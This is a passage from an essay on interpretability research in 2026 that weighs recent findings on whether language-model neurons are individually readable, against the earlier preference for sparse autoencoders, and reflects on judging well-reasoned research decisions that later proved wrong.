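More surprising results came from studying neurons directly, an approach many researchers had set aside in favor of autoencoders. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that ordinary neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's latents do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further. It looked separately at the positive and negative activations of neurons in an open language model and found that roughly 90 percent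 of these had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

Cammarata had helped to create the opposite impression. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and their account of it became standard evidence for superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, and that a neuron's functions often look unrelated only because researchers have not seen how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

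In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds both to the Gospel writer John and to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Those inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

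These findings do not yet settle the matter. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the 90 percent a rough figure, which depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Goodfire also stands to gain if interpretability looks promising. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations it tested raised one model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

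inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each token, a word or piece of a word. Even if each neuron is readable, nobody can read 286,000 of them per word without a great deal of automated help. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the results hold for companies' private models.

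Research on neurons has not overturned the result of DeepMind's test either. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, though neurons need no such training. If neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes, autoencoders are also less necessary for untangling them. The mistake now seems to have been neglecting neurons earlier, rather than dropping autoencoders.

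### Legitimate decisions and correct ones

Researchers had reasonable grounds for not pursuing neurons. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic rated how interpretable neurons in a small model were on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. Cammarata attributes the better results since then to improved tools and newer models that researchers lacked at the time. The researchers who gave up on neurons would have benefited greatly from being able to interpret them, and some others never stopped studying them.

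If Cammarata is right, many of these researchers made a well-reasoned decision that turned out to be wrong. Such mistakes are unavoidable when research is uncertain. Suppose a funder correctly gives each of 20 projects a 10 percent chance of success and turns them all down. If other people carry out all 20, two will succeed on average, and critics can call those rejections blunders. To judge the funder fairly, they would also have to count the projects that failed.

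A later success is therefore very weak evidence about motive. Neurons would have turned out equally readable whether researchers had abandoned them in good faith or to avoid an unwelcome answer, so the likelihood ratio, as the term was used for Project 259, is close to 1. A record of someone finding readable neurons in 2023 and hiding the result would be stronger evidence. A later failure doesn't show that a funder acted in good faith, either. If someone finished Pover's rat experiment today and learned nothing from it, we still wouldn't know why the sugar foundation refused to pay for the last 12 weeks.
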